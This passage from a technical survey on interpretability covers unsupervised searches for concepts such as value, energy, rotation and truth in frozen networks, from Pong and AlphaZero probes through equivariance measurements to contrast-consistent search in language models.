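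The method assumes that the network has learned a rescaled version of one quantity. A mixture of two conserved quantities has a gradient in a different direction, so the search would return a formula for the mixture. This can happen in practice. When Wetzel and colleagues fixed the angular momentum $L$ of their planets to make the network learn energy, the formula they fitted to its output was approximately

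$$90E + 87L - 175.$$

Every planet in the data had the same angular momentum $L$, so the output tracked energy alone. If the formula also held for planets with other values of $L$, the output would mix energy and angular momentum almost equally.

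## Searching trained game players and physics predictors

Outside language, the most direct test of an unlabelled search inside a frozen network used the video game Pong.

### Pong from both sides

Dumas and colleagues trained agents to play two-player Pong with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent first played against itself, then against a mix of its current and earlier versions. The agent they studied most used one image-processing network, the policy network, to choose actions and a separate one, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The critic must contain a value feature because it outputs that estimate. The policy network outputs only an action, but the researchers thought it probably needed to represent value internally to choose one.

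To build contrast pairs, they let two agents play each other and recorded what each player saw at every time step. With $s$ for one player's view, $s'$ for the other's and $f$ for the probe, their loss was

$$\underbrace{\big(f(s)+f(s')\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\Big[\big(1-|f(s)|\big)^2+\big(1-|f(s')|\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{informative}}.$$

The consistency term imposes antisymmetry. The informative term prevents collapse and is smallest when both readings are 1 or −1. For comparison, Dumas and colleagues also fitted probes to each layer using the critic's output as the label.

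In the critic's late layers, the unlabelled search found directions that resembled value, but only with certain versions of the informative term. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. The labelled probes did find value in the policy network, so the unlabelled search had missed it.

Both ball features satisfy the constraint perfectly. If the ball is on my side, it is not on my opponent's side, and if it is approaching me, it is moving away from my opponent. They also do better than the value itself on the informative term:

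| Reading | $f(s)$ | $f(s')$ | Consistency | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on my side | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball approaching me | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value when I am well ahead | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Value in an even rally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The critic rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed a player, so the last row describes most of the game. The loss therefore penalises a correct reading of the value in almost every state. Dumas and colleagues tried changing $\alpha$, but it did not help much. This may be because every row of the table has zero consistency loss, so the loss favours the ball features for any positive $\alpha$. A term that required only variation across states would remove the penalty on even positions, but it would still favour the most salient feature, and they report that the ball features were very salient in the middle layers.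 Value is probably easier to find in the critic's later layers because their purpose is to compute it.

One remedy is to normalise the activations. CCS does this for text by centring prompts that end in "yes" separately from those that end in "no", so that the probe cannot rely on the last word. In Pong, one could subtract the average activation for whichever side of the court the ball is on. But someone has to notice that feature and label it first, and if value differs on average between the two sides, the subtraction removes that difference too. Dumas and colleagues implemented a normalisation but never tested it thoroughly. They expect that finding every salient feature in a more complex game would be hard without supervision.

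The study was an early exploration, and its evidence consists of visualisations. The researchers did not score their probes against the true discounted reward or the critic's estimate. The critic's poor estimates also weaken the labelled baseline. A probe that detected only whether the ball had passed the paddle would match those labels fairly well, so matching them doesn't show that the policy network represents value during a rally. One reader suggested using artificial states in which the paddle misses the ball by a growing distance. The expected reward should change across these states while the ball's side and direction stay the same.

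### Adding the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation would exclude both ball features. The feature for the ball's side jumps from 1 to −1 when the ball crosses the middle of the court, although nobody has scored. A value can't change predictably like this without a reward to account for it.

When another reader asked how to search for value in single-player games, the team posted notes by Robert Klassert, one of the four researchers. The notes describe a plan for probing a near-optimal policy, starting with simple grid worlds and working up to games like Breakout. The researcher records games played by the policy and by several noisier versions of it, and fits a separate probe for the value of each version,

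$$v_i(s) = \tanh\big(\theta_i\cdot\tilde z(s) + b_i\big),$$

where $\tilde z(s)$ is the policy network's activation vector, normalised to have mean zero and standard deviation one in each coordinate. The loss combines some of these terms, with $v$ for the original policy and $v_i$ for a noisy one:

| Term to minimise | Purpose | Uses rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $\big(v(s_t) - r_t - \gamma v(s_{t+1})\big)^2$ | Bellman consistency | Yes |
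| $\big(v(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$, where $G_t$ is the discounted reward actually collected from $s_t$ onwards | Match the definition of value | Yes |
| Minus the variance of $v$ | Prevent collapse | No |
| $\big(v(s) - v_i(s) - \sigma_i(s)^2\big)^2$, where $\sigma_i(s)$ is learned | Noise should not improve the policy | No |

The second term is ordinary regression on labels. Klassert's notes suggest that it might be more stable than the first, because it doesn't compare the probe with its own later output. The fourth term needs no rewards, but it can't identify value by itself, because any direction $\theta$ in the activations can satisfy it. If both probes use $\theta$ and the noisy policy has a smaller $b_i$, then $v(s)$ exceeds $v_i(s)$ in every state, and the loss is zero if $\sigma_i$ can take any value. The two terms that do identify value both need rewards.

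The reader who asked the question objected that using the true reward felt like "cheating". The reader considered studying how a feature affects the agent's behaviour instead, but behaviour depends on the agent's predictions as well as its goals. The objection matters most when the agent's goals are unknown. If the researcher supplies the reward, the probe finds the value of states under that reward, even if the agent learned to pursue a different goal.

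Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, ran a similar probe on frozen language models. They treated each answer to a maths problem as an episode, with a final reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. They trained the probe, a small two-layer network, to minimise the squared Bellman error between consecutive word fragments. This method still needs a correctness label for each answer, but no labels for the states in between.

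They chose this method over direct regression partly because regression might rely on fixed properties of the question, such as its difficulty. The squared loss still allows this because of the double sampling problem. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, its first step determines whether it succeeds, and there is no discounting. The true value incurs a loss of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ when it moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1, and a reading that stays at 0.5 incurs the same loss at the end. The usual remedy is to hold the later estimate fixed while adjusting the earlier one.

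Xu and colleagues found that the probe worked about equally well when they kept less than 1 per cent of its inputs. They then set the most important 1 per cent of coordinates to zero in one early layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3, whereas zeroing random coordinates instead left it at 74.6. Scores on factual questions barely changed. The coordinates clearly matter for reasoning, but not necessarily because they represent value. Xu and colleagues caution that they may overlap with coordinates that just have large activations.

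### Chosen and rejected lines in AlphaZero

The structure in a search can also come from the agent's own decisions. AlphaZero combines a network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction $v$ in the network's activations. They looked for the direction with the smallest total absolute weight that satisfied

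$$v\cdot z^{+}_{t} \ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}_{t,j}$$

at every depth $t$, where $z^{+}_t$ is the activation vector along the chosen line and $z^{-}_{t,j}$ the one along a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. For a plan that prevents something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They excluded pairs of lines that the tree search had rated about equally, since the choice between those could be arbitrary.

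As written, the inequalities also hold when $v$ is zero, so a working version needs a non-collapse condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. Many different directions can also satisfy them, since one of the layers has 16,384 coordinates and a single position provides only a modest number of comparisons. An obvious candidate is a direction that tracks the network's own estimate of who is winning, which should usually be higher along the chosen line. Schut and colleagues expected many of the directions to represent familiar concepts or to apply to only one position.

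They therefore filtered the results, first by testing whether each concept could be taught. They selected positions that exemplified the concept, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves on some of them, and measured how often the two versions agreed on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter kept only directions that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

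Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions chosen with the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and then tried new ones. All four improved. This is evidence that the positions had something in common that a strong player could learn. But a before-and-after comparison of four people can't separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. It also doesn't show that the direction $v$ represents what the grandmasters learned, or that $v$ caused AlphaZero to choose the moves.

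The team had better evidence for the fitting procedure, which they tested on labelled concepts. Directions for the presence of particular pieces satisfied their constraints on 95 to 99 per cent of new examples, and ten training examples were often enough. Directions for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish did so on 73 to 77 per cent. These tests used labels to sort positions by whether they contained the concept, so they support the optimisation but not the assumption that a chosen line of play reveals a concept.

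### Whether game engines obey the symmetries

All these searches assume that the network's version of a concept obeys the relation that the true concept obeys. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how often this fails for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela gives each position an expected result between −1 and 1 for the player to move. They compared evaluations that should agree, or that should be exact opposites when the turn passes to the other player:

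| Change to the position | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.1 | By more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% |

The last row uses the largest difference among seven rotations and reflections of each position, and its positions were random, not taken from real games. Large errors were rare, but rotating or mirroring one of these boards could change Leela's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 per cent. Stockfish, with its neural network switched on, changed its evaluation by more than 0.05 in 25 per cent of side swaps, though the two engines' scales are not directly comparable.

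Leela's excellent score on side swaps is probably due to its input format. Like AlphaZero, it presents the board to its network from the perspective of the player to move, so a position and its swapped partner produce almost identical inputs. Such contrast pairs would be useless in a search for value, because every direction in the activations gives nearly the same reading on both positions and so satisfies the constraint whether or not it represents value.

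These measurements also reflect Leela's tree search, which covered 400 positions per evaluation. Fluri and colleagues repeated the test of recommended moves with one position per evaluation, which leaves the network's estimate without any lookahead. The evaluations before and after the move then differed by more than 0.1 in 32.9 per cent of cases, compared with 2.6 per cent with the full search. This test is close to the Bellman equation for optimal play, under which the best move should not change the value. Anyone probing the network's activations for this relation would thus be looking for one that the network's own estimates often violate.

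A violated symmetry lowers the target's ranking among the candidates. Suppose the network's estimate is 0.6 for one player and −0.5 for the other. In the Pong loss, the mismatch adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$, while material balance, which cancels exactly, adds nothing. The informative term adds $0.4^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.41$ for the same estimate, so a violation of this size lowers the ranking less than a badly chosen non-collapse term does. But a search that accepted only exact antisymmetry would reject the network's estimate and keep the material balance.

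### Energy in predictors of motion

Researchers studying physics predictors have mostly looked for known quantities whose values they already had. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses joined by springs, written as text, and asked it to continue the sequence. They correlated each coordinate of the activations with the system's energy, which they knew from the simulation. Some coordinates correlated much more strongly with energy than with random numbers of the same size. Correlations with kinetic and potential energy peaked in the middle layers and grew as the input history got longer.

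Total energy is a difficult target for this method because it never changes within a trajectory. Song and colleagues point out that this lowers its correlation with activations that do change. Also, their 20 trajectories provide only 20 different energies. The model has 5,120 coordinates per layer, and if these were independent and steady within each trajectory, the best of them would reach a correlation of about 0.7 with any 20 numbers by chance. The random comparison accounts for this only if it uses one random number per trajectory, not a new one at every step. Kinetic and potential energy vary over time, so this problem affects the evidence for them less.

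A network can also encode energy without using it to make predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe fitted to known energies recovered them almost perfectly. They then replaced the reading along the probe's direction with its value from another state and checked whether the prediction changed to match. The correlation between the change in the reading and the change in the prediction was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends only on its energy, the correlation was 0.97. This second result is less surprising, since predicting the height requires information about energy.

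These findings give less reason to expect that freezing a network will limit an unlabelled search to concepts the network uses. A pendulum's current position and velocity determine its next state, so a network can predict that state without computing energy. A direction for energy may exist only because a layer with many coordinates can express many functions of its input.

### Forces and orbits

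Similar questions arise in a dispute about planetary motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But after they trained it further on a small sample of the true gravitational forces, it predicted other forces poorly. When they fitted formulas to these predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, one of which made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one physical law.

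In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the input format. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu's team switched to continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

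| Past positions visible | $R^2$ for forces | $R^2$ for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A network given only two positions has to compute the planet's acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Using a hundred positions also gave more accurate long-range predictions. So a network can predict orbits well while only partly representing forces, and whether it represents them precisely depends on how it was built.

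The two teams also used different tests. Vafa's test trains the network further, which changes its weights, so a failure afterwards may not reflect what the activations contained before. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that such "invasive adaptation" corrupts latent physics, and it defends linear probes instead. It argues that when a model predicts small changes of state, the model's prediction error and the nonlinearity of the physics limit the probe's error. But a probe can succeed on information the network ignores, as it did for Liao and Cao. Vafa's test at least examines what the network does with new tasks.

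Both sides relied on known target values. Vafa's team trained on true forces, and Liu's team fitted probes to true forces and orbital parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires researchers to know in advance what to look for.

### A search by conservation

The closest published attempt at the conservation search that Hänni proposed appears to be *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026). The researchers trained DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict future observations, only on video of a swinging pendulum. They then froze the network and looked for a number, computed from its internal state, that stayed nearly constant as the network predicted successive steps. This tested conservation in the network's own predictions, which may not match the real pendulum.

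Separately trained networks yielded nearly identical quantities that resembled energy. Correlation with energy is weak evidence by itself, because six untrained networks contained polynomial functions of their internal state that correlated with energy at up to 0.908. A more informative control used networks trained on pendulums with friction, which contained no comparably conserved quantity. Theory predicts this because friction brings almost every swing to the same resting state. A continuous quantity that stayed constant throughout each swing would therefore have the same value almost everywhere.

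The researchers also tested whether the quantity mattered for prediction. It slowly drifted in long predictions, and correcting the drift improved forecasts 50 steps ahead in every network trained without friction. Random corrections of the same size usually made forecasts worse. This result is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it connects the quantity to the network's errors.

A frictionless pendulum is the easiest case for such a search because, at least among ordinary back-and-forth swings, any continuous conserved quantity must be a function of energy. Planets would be harder because several quantities stay constant along an orbit. The ones that Liu and colleagues found encoded almost linearly in their long-history transformer include the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. A search for constancy in the network's activations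 could therefore return any of these or any weighted mixture of them. It could not return the force, because the force changes direction along every orbit and also changes in strength unless the orbit is a circle.

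## Equivariance measured inside trained networks

The force on a planet is equivariant, though not conserved. If the whole solar system is rotated by ninety degrees, every force rotates by ninety degrees too. A researcher can therefore rotate the inputs and look for the part of the activations that rotates with them, without labelling any forces.

### Fitting a map to activations

The researcher runs a frozen network on some inputs $x_i$ and on their transformed versions $Tx_i$, records both sets of activations, and fits a matrix $M$ that turns one set into the other:

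$$\min_M \sum_i \big\|z(Tx_i) - M z(x_i)\big\|^2$$

The next step is to test $M$ on new inputs, because a matrix for 4,096 coordinates has nearly 17 million entries and can easily overfit. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) reports this problem even with hand-designed features that count the edge directions in each small cell of an image. Rotating an image by 180 degrees only reorders these features, so an exact map exists, but ordinary least squares on 1,000 images failed to find it. Restricting each output to depend on a few inputs recovered the map exactly.

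A small error can also mean that the activations hardly changed. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) therefore divides the error of the fitted map by the error of assuming no change. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the map is no better than assuming no change.

If $M$ passes these tests, its eigenvectors show which directions the transformation fixes, flips or rotates. A quarter turn repeated four times restores the image, so $M^4$ should be close to the identity. Three formulas then split any activation vector $z$:

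$$z_{\text{fixed}} = \tfrac14(I+M+M^2+M^3)z,\qquad z_{\text{flipped}} = \tfrac14(I-M+M^2-M^3)z,\qquad z_{\text{rotated}} = \tfrac12(I-M^2)z$$

Suppose four units respond to arrows pointing up, left, down and right, and an image gives the activations $(6,3,0,1)$. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, what pointed up now points left, what pointed left now points down, and so on, so the activations become $(1,6,3,0)$. The four orientations of this one image give four linearly independent vectors, which are enough to determine $M$.

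| Part | Reading | Before | After a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Average of all four units | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Flipped | (up − left + down − right) / 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rotated | (up − down) / 2, (left − right) / 2 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

The fixed part measures how much arrow there is in total, and the flipped part compares vertical with horizontal. The rotated part is a point in a plane, at about 18 degrees from the "up" axis before the turn and 108 degrees after it. This plane therefore represents the arrow's direction, and finding the plane required no direction labels.

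### What the plane leaves open

The researcher needs one image with a known direction to tell which angle in the plane means "up", just as the weekday circle needed one labelled Monday.

Quarter turns also don't determine which way the reading moves between them. Let $\theta$ be the arrow's true direction. The reading $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ turns by 90 degrees with the image, but so does $(\cos 3\theta, -\sin 3\theta)$. The angle of this second reading is $-3\theta$, so a quarter turn changes it by −270 degrees, which is the same as +90. But if the image turns by 10 degrees, the second reading turns by 30 degrees in the opposite direction. Adding smaller turns to the data therefore excludes it.

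The reading may also mix quantities that transform in the same way, such as the departure and arrival days of the train journeys. Rotating a photograph of a car rotates the car's heading, its shadow and the horizon by the same angle. To separate them, the researcher would have to turn the car without moving the sun. This is easy with a simulator but may be impossible with a collection of photographs.

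### Measurements in image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi then fitted such maps inside AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They fed it transformed images, used a fitted map to undo the transformation at one layer, and let the remaining layers finish the classification. The network's top answer was wrong for 43 per cent of untransformed images. The table shows its error rate on transformed images.

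| Where the map acts | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| First convolutional layer | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Third | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Fifth | 44% | 51% | 53% |

A linear map could thus undo a vertical flip or a quarter turn almost completely in the first layer, but less well in the fifth. Horizontal flips needed no map because the network had learned to be invariant to them. By the fifth layer, 99.6 per cent of its channels were approximately invariant to a horizontal flip, compared with 18 per cent for a vertical one.

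These results relied partly on labels. From the third layer onwards, Lenc and Vedaldi got much better classification by training the map to help the rest of the network predict the correct ImageNet label. Maps fitted to the activations alone reproduced the activations more closely but classified worse. The maps trained on labels show that the information survives the transformation, but are weaker evidence about how the activations themselves change.

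Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured very small transformations instead. Let $T_t$ be a shift or rotation of size $t$, and $\rho(T_t)$ the matching change in the output. They transform the input, undo the expected change in the output, and compute how fast the result moves away from the original:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\rho(T_t)^{-1} f(T_t x)\,\Big|_{t=0}$$

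This *Lie derivative* is zero for a perfectly equivariant function. Averaging its square and dividing by the number of outputs gives an error score that needs no labels. The researcher must specify $\rho$ in advance, whereas Lenc and Vedaldi learned it from data, so the score measures an expected symmetry and does not search for a subspace.

Gruver and colleagues computed the score for 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower equivariance errors under shifts. Although convolutional networks were designed around shift symmetry, they were no more equivariant than transformers of equal accuracy. Using 100 ImageNet images, the researchers analyzed the error layer by layer and traced much of it to *aliasing*, in which fine detail that a coarse grid cannot represent turns into false coarse detail. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and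 even less so on medical images unlike any in their training data. A map fitted on one collection of images may therefore fail on another.

*SEIS* (2026) introduces a score that does not require knowing the transformation, and finds that convolutional encoders move from equivariance to invariance with depth. Later layers may therefore have discarded orientation, so a search for it should start in the earlier ones.

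### Dictionaries that account for symmetry

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a dictionary of directions from unlabeled activations and represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of those directions. Symmetry makes this harder because if a network represents a triangle differently at each of four orientations, the dictionary may need four unconnected entries for "triangle".

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) gives each dictionary entry one block per transformation. The method learns to reconstruct the activations for all transformed versions of an image from the activations for the untransformed image. Comparing an entry's blocks shows how the feature responds to each transformation. In one layer of the image network InceptionV1, curve features and line features produced clearly different patterns.

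The size of such a dictionary grows with the number of transformations. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by separating the feature from its orientation. They train the autoencoder to give an image and its rotated versions the same code, and separately fit a matrix $M$ so that $M^p$ predicts the effect of $p$ quarter turns on the activations. They tested $M$ on small networks trained on drawings of shapes and on larger pretrained ones. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the transformed activations that each prediction explains. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the fraction by which $M$ reduces the prediction error compared with leaving the activations unchanged.

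| Network and images | $R^2$, activations left unchanged | $R^2$, fitted $M$ | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Pretrained vision transformer, shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Pretrained galaxy network | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Pretrained blood-cell transformer | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

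Erdogan and Lucic conclude that a linear map explains most of what rotation does to activations. Their evidence is convincing for the two small autoencoders. In the pretrained networks, most of the $R^2$ comes from activations that hardly change, and a single matrix does not explain between a third and two thirds of the change that does occur. Splitting these networks' activations into fixed, flipped and rotated parts would therefore be only approximately right.

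To test the dictionaries, they trained classifiers on the codes or the reconstructed activations and compared the results with five baselines: group crosscoders and two kinds of sparse autoencoder, each in a narrow version and a version four times as wide. The tasks included recognising shapes and their orientations, four types of galaxy and 18 types of blood cell. The equivariant dictionaries gave the most accurate classifiers on all three datasets, even though they often reconstructed the activations less accurately than the baselines. Lenc and Vedaldi found the same mismatch between reproducing activations and classifying well.

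These tests used labels, but the dictionary and $M$ did not. However, the method treats each image's original orientation as the reference for its rotated copies. A galaxy has no natural upright position, so its reference orientation is arbitrary and depends on how the picture was taken.

A more flexible approach is to learn a space in which the transformation becomes simple. *MIRROR* (2026) freezes a pretrained image autoencoder for robot data and trains a second encoder on its output, so that each transformation is a fixed matrix in the new space. This approach can capture transformations that do not act linearly on the original activations. But a flexible encoder might create the structure itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the frozen network already had it.

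### Addition on a circle

The whole group is known for small networks trained on modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. The network represented each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of $2\pi k a/113$ for a few frequencies $k$. For each frequency, the cosine and sine are coordinates in a plane, and adding 1 to $a$ rotates the point in that plane, by about 45 degrees when $k=14$.

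The network then combined the angles of its two inputs and scored each possible answer $c$ by a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\big).$$

These terms all peak together when $c$ is the correct sum. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five main frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

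The input vectors contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used. The six planes turn by different amounts, so by Schur's lemma a linear search will not confuse them. But a search by symmetry would accept all six. Only the removal experiments and an analysis of later layers showed which ones mattered.

Knowing the transformation here is almost the same as having labels. To fit a map for "add one", the researcher must know which input follows which. Since the 113 numbers form a single cycle, that order determines every label once one input is chosen as zero.

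The researcher also has to choose the right group. In multiplication modulo 7, starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Multiplication by 3 is a rotation if the numbers are placed in this order, but not if they are in counting order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports this effect in a trained transformer. The transformer's representation of numbers needed only a few frequencies when analysed by multiplication. It had seemed to need many when analysed by addition, and earlier researchers had concluded that the transformer's algorithm was harder to interpret.

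### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found the weekday and month circles in language models without using labels. It grouped similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, then looked for groups whose activations formed a shape that did not split into simpler features. The names of the days were used only afterwards, to colour the plots, which showed that the points followed calendar order.

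In ordinary text, the rest of the sentence scatters the activations around each weekday's position on the circle. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six. For each excerpt, they subtracted the average of the seven activation vectors, which removes the fixed part in the split described above. The scatter around each weekday fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, so the context had mostly moved all seven days together without rotating them.

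Month circles can form even in models that do no calendar arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues found them in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. This fits their proof that such circles arise when those frequencies depend only on the distance between two months. A circle this regular therefore suggests, but does not establish, a mechanism like the one in Nanda and colleagues' network, in which "three days after Friday" is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn.

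The circle remained even when every co-occurrence of two months was removed from the statistics. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of such words was enough to recover the order of the months, whereas number words were not. A language model could therefore learn the circle from its training text even if it never used the circle for arithmetic.

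In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses it. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and copied parts of its activations from one question to another to locate where it combines the two inputs. It did so in layer 18, at the last word of the question. They found the month circle at the word "August" throughout the network, but at the last word they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

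The model instead adds ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. It never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, tended to produce "February".

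At layer 18, the model represents numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. A twelve-step rotation is therefore the wrong symmetry to search for at this layer. Adding twelve months to a question doesn't change the correct answer, but the model represents the sums 9 and 21 differently here, even though both lead to September. Setting 28 neurons in the layer to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

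In these experiments, Feucht and colleagues used known answers to find which parts of the activations to copy, and trained their probes for the periods on known sums. The symmetry had suggested a plausible mechanism, but they needed labels and interventions to find the actual one.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* had reported interventions showing that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles in calendar arithmetic. The two findings may be compatible. If later layers use the circle at "August" to identify the month in the question, changing the circle will change the answer, even if those layers then convert the month into a number and add.

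The same paper suggested that the weekday circle tracks time continuously, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. If so, the hours of a day should spread over the roughly 51 degrees between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved the reading by at most 6.3 degrees, and that phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. They then pushed the activations halfway round to the next day and asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This moved the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. They also used the difference between early and late times to find a direction outside the circle. Pushes of the same size along that direction made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

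## Negation and paraphrase in language models

Negation applies to any statement, whereas shifting by a day or rotating by ninety degrees applies to only a few concepts. A researcher can also write the negation without knowing whether the statement is true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on this, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than other searches of its kind.

### CCS step by step

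Burns and colleagues start from questions with two possible answers and proceed as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by each answer. "Are cats mammals?" gives the texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record the activations at the last word fragment.
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average over all "No" texts from each "No" text.
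4. Fit a linear probe, $p = \sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde z + b)$, to the normalised activations $\tilde z$. Start from ten random directions and keep the result with the lowest loss.
5. Average the two readings for each question to get an answer.

A hypothetical model with only two coordinates illustrates the arithmetic. The first coordinate depends on the last word, and the second depends on whether the text is true. The probe reads the second coordinate, with $\theta=(0,1)$ and $b=0$.

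| | "Cats… Yes" | "Cats… No" |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (5, 3) | (−5, −1) |
| Average over all questions | (5, 1) | (−5, 0.5) |
| Normalised activations | (0, 2) | (0, −1.5) |
| Probability from the probe | 0.881 | 0.182 |

The two probabilities should sum to one, so the consistency term is $(0.881 - (1 - 0.182))^2 = 0.004$. The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability, $0.182^2 = 0.033$, so the total loss is 0.037. The probability of "yes" is the average of 0.881 and $1 - 0.182$, which is 0.85.

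Without normalisation (step 3), a probe could read the first coordinate instead. It would output 0.993 for every "Yes" text and 0.007 for every "No" text, so it would answer "yes" to every question with a loss of about 0.00005. Normalisation prevents this by setting the first coordinate to zero on both texts.

Normalisation works best when about half of the correct answers are "yes". Suppose nine in ten are, and the truth coordinate is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The average over the "Yes" texts is then 0.8. Subtracting it leaves a true "Yes" text with a value of only 0.2, which a little noise could make negative. Burns and colleagues used labels to balance their datasets.

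The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing $\theta$ in the example gives probabilities of 0.119 and 0.818 and a loss of 0.018, which is lower than before. On a question with the opposite answer and mirrored activations, the original direction would have the lower loss, so the two directions have equal loss over balanced data. Burns and colleagues scored each test set with both directions and reported the higher accuracy.

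They also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that both are true is also false, and the group containing it is the false group. This works only if the model represents the truth of combined statements, not only simple ones.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering review sentiment, article topics, logical entailment, story endings and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each of nine datasets and 500 from the tenth, and fitted the probes on 60 per cent of the examples.

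Their main baseline was *zero-shot prompting*, asking the model a question without showing it any solved examples. They calibrated it by moving the threshold until the model gave each answer half the time. The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
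| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Top principal component | 65.7% | 77.0% | 60.8% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
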